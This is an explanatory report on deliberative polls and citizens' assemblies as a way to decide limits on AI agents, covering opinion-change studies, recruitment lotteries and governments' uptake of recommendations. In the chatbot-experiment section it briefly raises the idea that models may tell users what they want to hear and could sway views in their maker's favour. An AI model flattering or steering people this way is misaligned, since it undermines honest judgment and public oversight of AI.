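The most likely reason for the conflict with Sunstein is that deliberative polls remove the conditions he blames. The briefing and the experts present both sides, and random assignment groups people who would seldom meet. Participants never vote by show of hands and give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire, so nobody else in the group knows whether they gave in. Sunstein's argument applies most clearly to ordinary conversation, in which people mostly talk to those who already agree with them.

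Citizens' assemblies bring back some of the pressure to agree that deliberative polls reduce. Because members vote on a joint text, the few who still object may feel that they are holding everyone up. When opinions converge, an outsider can't tell how many members were persuaded and how many were just being agreeable. The good record of deliberative polls therefore doesn't necessarily apply to assemblies. An operator could check by giving members a confidential questionnaire just before the final vote and publishing both results.

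Random selection doesn't guarantee a balanced argument either. If 85 percent of the public wanted agents to ask before every payment, a typical group of 13 would have 11 members who agreed and two who didn't. The briefing and the experts would have to supply most of the case for the other side.

### Reading, listening and talking

People who change their minds at a deliberative poll may have learned something from the briefing or been persuaded by others at their table. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the sessions themselves in a 2002 experiment around New Haven, Connecticut (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The 133 participants discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport first and the other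 half to discuss tax sharing first, and surveyed everyone after the first session.

By then, all participants had received the same invitation and briefing and had eaten dinner with their groups, but each half had discussed only one of the issues, so each could serve as the control group for the other. This also avoids the main weakness of the Dallas comparison, because everyone in both halves had chosen to come. The published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), acknowledges that comparisons with ordinary control groups are less conclusive than full random assignment, since participants and controls drop out at different rates.

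People who had discussed tax sharing changed their opinions dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it didn't change theirs at all, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. The briefing seems to have done little on its own, though some people may not have read it. But each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of other participants from that of the experts. Few studies have compared a panel with people who get the same information and are pushed to think hard about it alone.

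*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which is encouraging. But the association varies with how an argument's quality is judged, so the result depends partly on what counts as a good argument.

Discussion had only a small effect on opinions about the airport. The region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times, so most people had already heard the arguments about the airport. Yale Daily News reported that 73 percent of participants supported expansion both before and after the weekend, although the share who strongly supported it fell from 49 to 41 percent. Other polls show a similar pattern. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* reports that, across seven of them, the correlation between how much participants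 knew beforehand and how far average opinion moved was −0.61. Seven polls is a small sample, but the political scientist Lindell also cites research in which less knowledgeable people change their opinions more.

Many questions about AI agents are closer to tax sharing than to the airport, because few people have spent a year reading about whether an agent should be able to accept a contract without asking. A panel on such a question could end up far from public opinion, so it should explain its reasons especially clearly to outsiders. Its conclusions would also depend heavily on the briefing and the experts, because members would have little prior knowledge to check them against.

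### Do preferences become more consistent?

Deliberation might also help a panel reach a coherent decision. Imagine that a panel has three options for purchases by agents: approval for every purchase (*Every*), approval above a spending cap (*Cap*) and no approval (*None*). Its members divide into three equal groups:

- The first group prefers *Every* to *Cap* to *None*.
- The second prefers *Cap* to *None* to *Every*.
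- The third prefers *None* to *Every* to *Cap*.

Two-thirds of the panel prefer *Every* to *Cap*, two-thirds prefer *Cap* to *None*, and two-thirds prefer *None* to *Every*. Each option loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts *Every* against *Cap* first, *Every* wins and then loses to *None*. If the chair starts with *Cap* against *None*, *Cap* wins and then loses to *Every*. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner, which would be a serious defect in a binding panel.

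The problem disappears if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, because at least one option then beats or ties with every other. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With the options in the order *Every*, *Cap*, *None*, members who like *None* best and *Cap* least break the pattern.

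In practice, a large group almost never meets this condition perfectly, so researchers measure how near it comes:

S = m / n

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the size of the largest subset whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line. If four people out of five fit the pattern, S is 0.8. S rose by an average of 0.10 across 13 issues in earlier deliberative polls, and by 0.13 on the ten that had received low or moderate public attention.

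The New Haven researchers also checked whether participants' ratings of the options predicted their choices between them. After deliberation, the match improved in two of the three comparisons and fell slightly in the third. Deliberation seems to make preferences somewhat more consistent, though consistent preferences can still rest on factual errors.

The New Haven experiment also comes close to one of the tests of fair procedure, that a second panel should reach a similar result. Before discussion, state incentives for towns to share tax revenue would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote. After discussion, the winning option would have been for towns to try to reach a voluntary agreement. Each half of the sample made this switch separately, while discussing the issue, so it is unlikely that a few persuasive individuals were responsible. But both halves had the same organisers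 and briefing, so the result can't show whether a panel run by somebody else would have agreed.

### What is left after ten months

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the Dallas deliberators and controls in July 2020, ten months after the event. The paper combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The deliberators' average scores were as follows:

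| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Between 70 and 85 percent of the shift on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had gone. Health care was the exception, but after comparing participants with the controls, the researchers concluded that the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

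Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine a panel whose job is to advise, because the commissioner wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and nobody expects them to remember every argument a year later. That seems right for a single decision, just as a verdict stands after the jurors have forgotten the testimony. But if a panel with a standing veto over increases in AI autonomy met once and then voted on new proposals for two years, its later votes might reflect little of what it had learned. It would have to deliberate again before each vote or be replaced by a new panel.

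The reversion suggests that Lee is right, at least about weekend events, that deliberation doesn't turn members into a class apart and that they soon become ordinary citizens again. But it also casts doubt on the claim that a panel reveals what people "really" think, because ten months later the Dallas participants' views were much closer to their original opinions.

One lasting difference was in voting intention. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of the deliberators intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. Among the controls, Biden's lead was just under 4 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", because the deliberators were following the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions.

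This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares where the groups stood a year later, not how far each had moved. The deliberators were already more liberal than the controls before Dallas, and the share of Republicans among them was about 5 percentage points lower. These starting differences probably don't explain everything, since the researchers used the controls' characteristics to predict the deliberators' votes and still found unexpectedly high support for Biden among people with middling scores. But the change in policy opinions over the weekend accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference between the groups in support for Biden, and most of that difference remains unexplained.

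### Deliberation compared with a chatbot

A recent experiment shows how much opinions can change without any other people in the conversation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked them about proposals from earlier deliberative polls. The 65 proposals came from four polls held between 2019 and 2023 and covered subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The control group talked to a model about travel.

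The conversations lasted only ten minutes on average, but they tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as a deliberative poll had. Changes in the controls' opinions showed no such relationship, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't by itself explain the result. The six models, all from 2025, had very similar effects.

But the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the original polls, the average gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. In the chatbot experiment it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this. Together with the New Haven results, these findings suggest that much of the average change comes from encountering arguments and having to respond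 to them, which a chatbot can provide, but that narrowing the gap between opponents may require them to meet.

Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a model influences people in a good way. They trust the polls partly because participants get balanced materials and a chance to hear from opponents, but their experiment doesn't test whether the polls lead people to better opinions. It would be circular to cite the match between polls and chatbots as proof that either improves people's judgment.

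If a company replaced its panel with thousands of cheap chatbot conversations, as these results might tempt it to do, its own model would be influencing people's views about how much freedom to give its AI agents. Hewitt and colleagues say that departures from the polls would be especially worrying if they benefited a model's maker. The same concern applies if panel members use a chatbot to prepare for their sessions.

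### Whether the new opinion is better

None of these experiments can show that people's opinions improved, because nobody can observe what each person would think with unlimited time and information. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs. Participants usually learn a great deal, and Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier polls those who knew the most at the end tended to have changed their views the most. This suggests that learning drives much of the change, but what people learn depends on what the organisers tell them.

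Moderation is not a reliable sign either. Lindell observes that researchers normally see it as the desirable outcome of deliberation, on the theory that people with extreme opinions discover merit in other positions. But if agents often leaked their users' private messages, a strict ban on access to inboxes might be the right policy, and a panel that gave it up for a compromise would have made a mistake.

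Some evidence counts against the suspicion that organisers steer panels towards their own politics. In Dallas, participants moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy, where Democrats turned against several expensive proposals from their own side. Still, Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, co-wrote both the Dallas and the New Haven studies, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method.

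Researchers could test competence more directly by asking panel members to make predictions that can be checked later. For example, members could predict, before and after deliberating, how many unwanted purchases agents would make under each proposed rule, and researchers could check the predictions after a year. Better predictions after deliberation would show that members had come to understand the options, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

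It is also unclear whether a panel's opinion would survive a political campaign. In Dallas, moderators made sure that people heard both sides. A company fighting a new limit on its agents would have no such duty, and could spend heavily on adverts about the inconvenience of approving every purchase. The Dallas participants' views did drift back during a bitter election campaign, but the surveys can't separate the campaign's influence from ordinary forgetting, and nobody was campaigning against the panel's conclusions. To find out, researchers would have to show former members one-sided adverts against a rule they had supported, and then survey them again.

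## Recruitment records: whom the panels represent

A panel can show what an informed public would think only if its members resemble the public. Organisers choose whom to invite, but most people they invite refuse. A careful lottery can make up for some of these refusals.

### The two-stage lottery

An operator holds one lottery to decide whom to invite and a second to draw the panel from those who accept. The first lottery can be weighted towards people who seldom reply. Climate Assembly UK sent 20 percent of its 30,000 letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes, according to The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. But a lottery can reach only people on its list, and Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and residents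 of informal settlements.

The second stage uses quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar ranges for age, education and region. According to the University of Zurich, most of the 2,004 people who registered for the Swiss Citizens' Assembly 2025 were men, and the second draw corrected this. Lisbon's assembly had no such correction, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that its members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

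### Fair chances within the quotas

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose non-graduates are half the population but only 100 of the 400 volunteers. If a panel of 40 needs 20 non-graduates, each non-graduate has a 20 percent chance of being selected, and each graduate about 7 percent.

Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but older selection programs added a lot more. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how these programs filled seats one at a time, picking at random from the people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of getting a seat. When the researchers ran one widely used program on data from ten real assemblies, it gave some volunteers almost no chance in nine of them. In the largest pool, 1,727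 people had volunteered for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4 percent, but for the unluckiest volunteers it was at most 0.03 percent. These tended to be people with several traits overrepresented in the pool.

Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each of a set of panels that meet the quotas, then draws one. A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. The algorithm makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. If Ann, Bea and Carl volunteer for a panel of one woman and one man, the possible panels are Ann with Carl and Bea with Carl. LEXIMIN gives each panel a probability of one half, so Ann and Bea have equal chances and Carl is certain of a seat.

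A real pool allows far too many panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then finds the valid panel that would improve fairness the most, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably as fair as the quotas permit. For the pool of 1,727, this method raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03 percent to 2.6 percent.

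The draw can also take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped turn the result into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 47 of them knew that their chance was 4.7 percent. This meets part of the test of fair procedure, because outsiders can check that nobody picked the members by hand. But LEXIMIN equalises chances only among volunteers, so people who throw the letter away have no chance of being picked.

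### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first session, and some members withdraw or fail to appear. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. These dropouts undo some of what the quotas achieved. The researchers suspect that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope with an illness or a childcare problem.

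Organisers keep alternates on standby, sometimes by drawing a whole second panel with the same quotas. Assos and colleagues instead use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out. Their program simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. It accounts for combinations of traits. If a 20-year-old without a degree leaves, another young non-graduate restores both quotas, while a young graduate restores only the age quota.

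In simulations that assumed correct dropout estimates, a group of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as having the entire pool on standby. When tested on the actual dropouts from three US assemblies, the full method seemed to do best in one. A version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better in the other two, though one of these had lost only one member. The data were patchy, so better records might improve the estimates. The method also chooses alternates without a lottery, which gives up some of the equality that LEXIMIN protects.

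### How many people accept

Organisers lose far more people before the draw than after it. In an OECD database of assemblies and similar panels, Spada and Peixoto found that the median acceptance rate was 4 percent among the 343 cases with a recorded rate, and that nine in ten of those cases had a rate below 11 percent.

Organisers count acceptances in different ways, which makes the rates hard to compare. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 (55 percent) expressed interest and 1,155 (23 percent) agreed to enter the pool. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) describes an Austrian assembly of the same name, held in 2024 on wealth inequality, which sent 10,000 invitations and attracted about 1,400 volunteers, or 14 percent. The assembly paid members €1,200 per weekend and provided childcare and interpreters.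 Two Irish assemblies in the OECD database had rates of 10 and 7.5 percent, and a Belgian one had 3 percent.

A low acceptance rate can bias a panel if people's reasons for refusing are related to the question. Jacquet studied people who had declined to join one of three panels. Some were busy with their private lives or had scheduling conflicts. Others disliked public meetings, doubted their own competence, felt alienated from politics or expected the panel to have no influence. Several of these reasons could be related to opinions about AI agents. People with no free weekends may be especially keen to have an agent run their errands, and people who feel alienated from politics may also distrust the companies that sell agents.

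### Why quotas don't remove self-selection

An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that half the public supports giving AI agents more freedom and half opposes it. An operator sends out 20,000 invitations, and about 10,000 reach each side. Supporters accept at a rate of 4 percent and opponents at 2 percent, so the pool contains 400 supporters and 200 opponents:

share of supporters = 400 / (400 + 200) = two-thirds

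Suppose also that these rates don't vary by sex, age or education. Quotas on those traits then make no difference, because two-thirds of the volunteers in every group are supporters. A panel of 150 would have about 100 supporters and 50 opponents, even if it matched the census on all three traits. If nobody changed their mind, a proposal that divided the public evenly would pass by two to one.

Quotas correct the imbalance only as far as the chosen traits predict people's attitudes. If most opponents were over 60, an age quota would give some of them seats. The operator could also ask about AI on the reply form and reserve 75 seats for each side. This would balance the panel's numbers, but the 2 percent of opponents who accepted might still be milder or more trusting than the 98 percent who didn't.

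Two national panels in Sweden suggest that attitude quotas help but leave a gap of this kind. Daw, in *Who’s in the Room?*, compared members' answers before deliberation with those from national surveys. A panel on food policy, which had only demographic and geographical quotas, differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions. Its members were more concerned about the climate and more supportive of government intervention. A climate assembly that also had quotas for party preference and worry about the climate differed on only 3 of 26. However, the most extreme climate sceptics were missing from both panels. The quotas may not deserve all the credit for the improvement, since the climate assembly also paid more. Its members received 8,000 kronor, or about 715 euros, according to Bürgerrat's *Come to an agreement!*

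The Good Council used LEXIMIN, and its members closely matched the Austrian population across 35 categories. Disslbacher and colleagues surveyed volunteers who had not been selected and compared them with about 1,000 other Austrians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the public's average support for wealth and inheritance taxes was 0.76. Volunteers scored about 0.11 higher than members of the public with similar characteristics and were more politically active. The exact gap is uncertain because only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers joined the study and the comparison group was not a random sample. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress, started the council because she thought the government was doing too little about wealth inequality, and people who agreed with her may have been more willing to volunteer. A panel convened by an AI company could similarly attract the company's admirers.

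Similarly, *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* finds that Conservative voters volunteered less often for climate panels than supporters of left-leaning parties. The bias isn't always large, though. In *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) judged the French assembly broadly representative, though its members seemed somewhat more favourable to climate policies at the start.

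Volunteers can also differ from the general public in personality. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, studied one-day assemblies on crisis policy in Austria's nine states, to which organisers had invited 14,999 people. On a five-point scale of how far people feel in control of their lives, participants averaged 3.95 and the general public 3.50. People who feel more in control might overestimate how well others would cope with supervising an AI agent.

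Bechtold and colleagues also tested three versions of the invitation letter. The version that stressed the value of different perspectives attracted more volunteers than the standard one, which asked for ideas and solutions. It also narrowed the gap in feelings of control. The additional volunteers were mainly people who had finished high school, although the researchers had expected the letter to work best on those who hadn't.

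These studies compare volunteers or members with the general public, and none surveyed refusers separately. The public is a reasonable stand-in for refusers, because when at least 85 percent of people refuse, a sample of the public consists mostly of people who would have refused. A bigger limitation is that climate and tax policy divide people along party lines, and AI may not. Either enthusiasts or worried people might volunteer more readily for a panel on AI agents. An operator could find out by asking volunteers and a national sample the same questions about AI before the draw.

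### The margin of error

Even if everyone accepted, a panel could differ from the public by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, where a share *p* of the public holds an opinion, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95 percent of samples fall within this distance of the true figure. If 60 percent of the public supports a rule, the margins are as follows:

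| Sample size | Margin of error | Likely support in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 45% to 75% |
| 150 | 8 points | 52% to 68% |
| 500 | 4 points | 56% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 57% to 63% |

The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members, and three-quarters of the panels have fewer than 78. In about 7 percent of random samples of 40, the rule's supporters would be a minority. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

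A larger sample does not correct self-selection bias. In the invented example, a sample of 500 volunteers would show 67 percent support for freer AI agents, give or take 4 points, when the true figure is 50 percent.

The formula also applies only to the opinions that members bring with them. Once they start talking, they influence each other, and a persuasive member or a poor facilitator can move a whole panel. Spada and Peixoto therefore compare a panel to a single group in a clinical trial. To estimate what the whole public would decide after deliberating, organisers would have to divide a large representative sample into several independent panels and combine the results. Spada and Peixoto know of no case of this. It would be fairly easy with deliberative polls but harder with assemblies, because each would write different proposals.

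Some defenders of small panels rely on the 80 percent threshold that many assemblies use. If 80 percent of members support a proposal, even an error of nearly 30 points would leave a majority of the public in favour. Spada and Peixoto reply that people missing from a panel would have contributed arguments as well as votes. A panel might agree almost unanimously to let agents answer emails simply because no member had ever lost a client over a badly worded reply. A high threshold also favours the status quo, which for AI agents is usually whatever companies have already released.

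### What a small panel can claim

Spada and Peixoto support panels but want organisers to stop justifying them by saying that panels represent the population. They prefer more modest arguments, which fit the evidence better.

One defence of small panels is diversity, because they are much better at including a view than at measuring how common it is. Suppose that 5 percent of the public relies on an AI agent because of a disability. The chance that a random panel of 40 includes at least one of these people is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. If such people accept invitations at half the usual rate, the chance falls to about 65 percent, so the operator may need to reserve seats for them. However, a panel of this size cannot include every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto calculate that with five equal categories each for age, income, education and region, and two for gender, a panel would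 need at least 1,250 people to include every combination.

Another defence is that a lottery is hard to capture. When the Obama White House let the public submit questions online and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising marijuana, after a pro-legalisation group campaigned for votes. A company that sells AI agents could likewise urge its customers to flood an open consultation, but it couldn't control who is invited by lottery. So an equal chance of being invited is valuable even though most people who are invited decline.

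Panels can also include people whom earlier consultations missed. After a planning process in Vancouver failed to recruit renters, organisers held an assembly in 2014 that reserved places for them. Companies that sell AI agents already hear from their customers, so a panel could give seats to the shopkeepers and other strangers the agents contact.

These arguments support advisory panels better than binding ones. A regulator can learn from a well-argued objection without knowing how many people share it. But if a vote of 90 to 60 is supposed to bind everyone because it shows what the public would want, the panel has to represent the public's views in roughly the right proportions.

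### Online recruitment and people who are offline

Many researchers recruit through online survey panels, whose members have signed up with a research company to answer questionnaires, usually for small payments. This is quicker than posting thousands of letters, but it adds another layer of self-selection because members have already volunteered once. Spada and Peixoto warn that samples from these services and from social media adverts can leave out groups with poor internet access.

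Pollsters partly correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Weighting is awkward for a panel that makes decisions, because few members would accept another member having one and a half votes. It also can't add arguments that nobody raised in the discussion.

Leaving out people without internet access would be an especially serious problem for a panel on AI agents. They can't use a shopping agent themselves, but they may still have to deal with a clinic or landlord that uses an AI agent, and they have the most to lose if it replaces the person who answered the phone. A panel operator can reach them by post or in person, and can lend them tablets or hold the sessions face to face. Without these steps, an online panel could meet its quotas for age, sex and education and still include none of them.

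### Sampling for an agent used worldwide

An AI agent sold worldwide has no obvious population from which to draw a sample. Its users are the easiest group to sample because the company has a list of their accounts. But the list leaves out everyone else the agent deals with, including people whom the all-affected principle would count. The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose would face a similar problem.

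An operator could find some of these people by picking messages at random from the agent's logs and inviting the recipients. This would favour people who receive many messages, such as hotelkeepers, which may be reasonable if they bear most of the nuisance. But the company would have to give the operator the contact details of people who never agreed to share them.

An operator could sample all of humanity by choosing places instead of names. Spada and Peixoto mention a global citizens' assembly that used satellite imagery to distribute its invitations at random. But on a panel of 100, each member would stand for about 80 million people, and Kenya would get less than one seat on average. Such a panel could bring out objections that richer countries had overlooked, but it couldn't measure what Kenyans think.

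Separate panels in many countries, all with the same question and briefing, would be more informative. Fifty citizens' juries would cost about £4.2 million, based on the average cost the Institute for Government reports. Each jury would still have a wide margin of error, but together they could show whether people in different countries want similar limits on AI agents. If the limits people want differ between countries, a company would find it hard to justify a single default setting for all those countries.

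## Case records: what governments did with panels' recommendations

Most panels only advise, so their influence depends on what the commissioner does with their advice. Suppose a panel recommends that shopping agents ask before any purchase over €20. The company that convened the panel could adopt that threshold, set it at €200 instead, announce a €20 threshold that its engineers had already chosen, or praise the members' work and change nothing. In all four cases, it could truthfully say that it had considered the panel's advice.

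### How often governments follow panels

Uptake is what a commissioner does with a panel's recommendations, from ignoring them to enacting them. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, tracked proposals from public consultations in Spain. They counted a proposal as implemented only if the council had acted on it, because councils sometimes formally accept a proposal and then do nothing. They used a middle category for proposals that the council had altered or only partly carried out. This category is very broad, covering both an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got at weekends and a programme that the council started and then abandoned.

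Full implementation doesn't prove that a panel influenced the government, which may have intended to do the same thing anyway. To measure influence, researchers would have to know what the government would have done without the panel, and they have no control group for a national citizens' assembly.

Basic records are often missing too. mySociety, a British charity that builds tools for following politics, found no single place that listed UK assemblies or their conclusions. When it compiled its own register, it found ten assemblies missing from an earlier list and many broken links to older reports.

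The most quoted figures come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). The OECD had implementation data for 55 of 289 processes. In 76 percent of these, the authority implemented more than half of the recommendations. In 36 percent it implemented all of them, and in 11 percent none.

These figures leave out four-fifths of the database. About 42 of the 55 authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations they received. If none of the other 234 did, the true share would be 42 / 289, or 15 percent, and if all of them did, it would be (42 + 234) / 289, or 96 percent. Authorities are probably more willing to publish follow-up reports when they have progress to report, so the true share is likely to be below 76 percent. The OECD also included a panel only if decision-makers had agreed to respond to or act on its recommendations. Claudia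 Chwalisz, in her conclusion to the same report, acknowledges that information about implementation was extremely hard to find and that there is too little of it for a robust claim.

*Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, a review by People Powered, a non-profit that promotes public participation, draws on 66 studies from 24 countries. It reports 19 findings, each supported by at least three studies. According to its summary, members reliably gain knowledge and political confidence, people who only hear about an assembly may come to trust the government more, and assemblies can help legislators break a deadlock. The summary doesn't give the share of recommendations that governments adopted. Three studies of successful assemblies are enough to show that assemblies can break a deadlock, but not how often they do.

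People Powered has been more cautious about policy at its own events. Pope's *Why isn't everyone doing this?* reports that the message of a People Powered webinar in July 2026 was that quick policy change happens, but rarely. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a British climate research centre, finds that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy, perhaps because their recommendations are hard to absorb into policy processes.

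CAST and the OECD could both be right. Just over half of the processes in the OECD's database were local, and many dealt with matters such as town planning. A national climate assembly asks a government to confront carmakers, airlines and drivers all at once. A panel on AI agents could resemble either, depending on whether it asks a city to label its chatbot or a legislature to restrict a product with millions of users.

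### France's promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

From October 2019 to June 2020, the 150 randomly selected members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports that President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send every proposal "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put it directly into effect by executive action.

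The members adopted 149 measures. Macron then claimed a right to reject some of them, and turned down a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He undertook to implement the other 146, a figure that the International Energy Agency's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* repeats. The speed limit was the members' most divisive proposal, with only 60 percent in favour, according to *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*.

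Observers disagree about what became of them:

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in a changed form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The later count is from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025). The campaign group European Alternatives says France effectively implemented only 15 measures, or about 10 percent, which is close to Courant's figure for measures adopted intact.

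The date of Courant's count explains part of the gap. Courant counted what was in the government's climate bill and executive orders in 2021, before the government had time to do much else. The members had proposed a tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kg, which Courant lists among the bold ideas missing from the bill. But France did introduce a weight tax through its budget law. It applied from 1,800 kg in 2022, and the government lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg in 2024. A count based only on the climate law would therefore record the proposal as rejected, even though the government adopted a weaker version and later strengthened it.

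The middle column also leaves a lot of room for judgment. Members wanted to ban domestic flights on any route where the train takes less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the routes the members had in mind. People can count this as adoption or rejection depending on whether they want to show that the convention mattered or that Macron betrayed it. By both counts, the government adopted no more than a fifth of the measures intact.

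Averchenkova and colleagues also find that the French government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation, and that it responded more to detailed recommendations. The preference for incentives is discouraging for a panel that limits AI agents, since it is mostly proposing regulation, but its members can make their recommendations detailed. Several of the French convention's proposals had not been part of the political debate before it met, which suggests that the government was doing more than choosing items from its own plans.

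At a final session in February 2021, the members rated the government's response 3 out of 10. Courant reports that some regretted voting against sending most of their proposals to a referendum. Macron had agreed to hold a referendum on adding biodiversity to the constitution but later dropped the plan.

The promise was flawed from the start, because a president cannot guarantee what a parliament will pass. Ministers also negotiated over the proposals with industry and the members, which gave opponents a second chance to weaken them. The convention's members worked in five groups of about 30 and met as a full body mainly towards the end, so most voted on measures they had never examined. A minister who wanted to reject a measure could reasonably point out that only a fifth of the members had studied it.

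### Letting voters decide

Ireland puts some of its assemblies' recommendations to a national vote, as it must before changing its constitution. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the constitutional ban on most abortions. Of the members who voted, 87 percent opposed keeping the ban as it stood, and 64 percent favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee narrowed the recommendations over several months. In May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban, close to the share of members who had backed abortion without restriction. The law that followed allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks, but leaves out a separate ground for socio-economic reasons that most members had supported.

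This is probably the best-known success of any citizens' assembly, but it's hard to know how much the assembly contributed. Campaigners had fought the ban for decades, and public opinion had been moving in their direction. The assembly showed nervous politicians that a cross-section of citizens would go further than most parties had dared, and it gave them a proposal they could say wasn't theirs. Without it, the referendum might have come later or offered a more cautious change.

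A later Irish assembly, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, recommended in 2021 replacing the constitution's clause on women's duties in the home. The new clause would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The assembly also recommended extending the constitution's protection of the family to families not based on marriage. The government drafted its own wording and held two referendums in March 2024. Voters rejected both amendments, with 67.7 percent voting against the family amendment and 73.9 percent against the care amendment.

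Under the government's care amendment, the state would "strive to support" care that family members give each other, a much weaker duty than the assembly had proposed. Some opponents voted no because of this weakening, while others wanted to keep the old clause or found the phrase "durable relationships" in the family amendment too vague. The result therefore doesn't show how the assembly's own text would have done. The vote also came nearly three years after the assembly reported. When a government weakens a panel's proposal and then loses the vote, the defeat can discredit the panel as well as the government.

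The governments of the two Canadian provinces that held assemblies did not dilute the recommendations, because they had promised beforehand to put any recommended electoral system to a referendum. In 2004, British Columbia's assembly of about 160 members voted 146 to 7 to propose a form of proportional representation. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters supported it. But the government had required 60 percent of the vote, along with majorities in at least 60 percent of constituencies, so the proposal failed despite winning majorities in 77 of the 79 constituencies. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent voted for it.

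Ontario's assembly recommended a different proportional system in 2007, also by a large majority. The province set the same 60 percent threshold for its referendum, but only 37 percent voted for the change, so it would have failed under a simple majority too.

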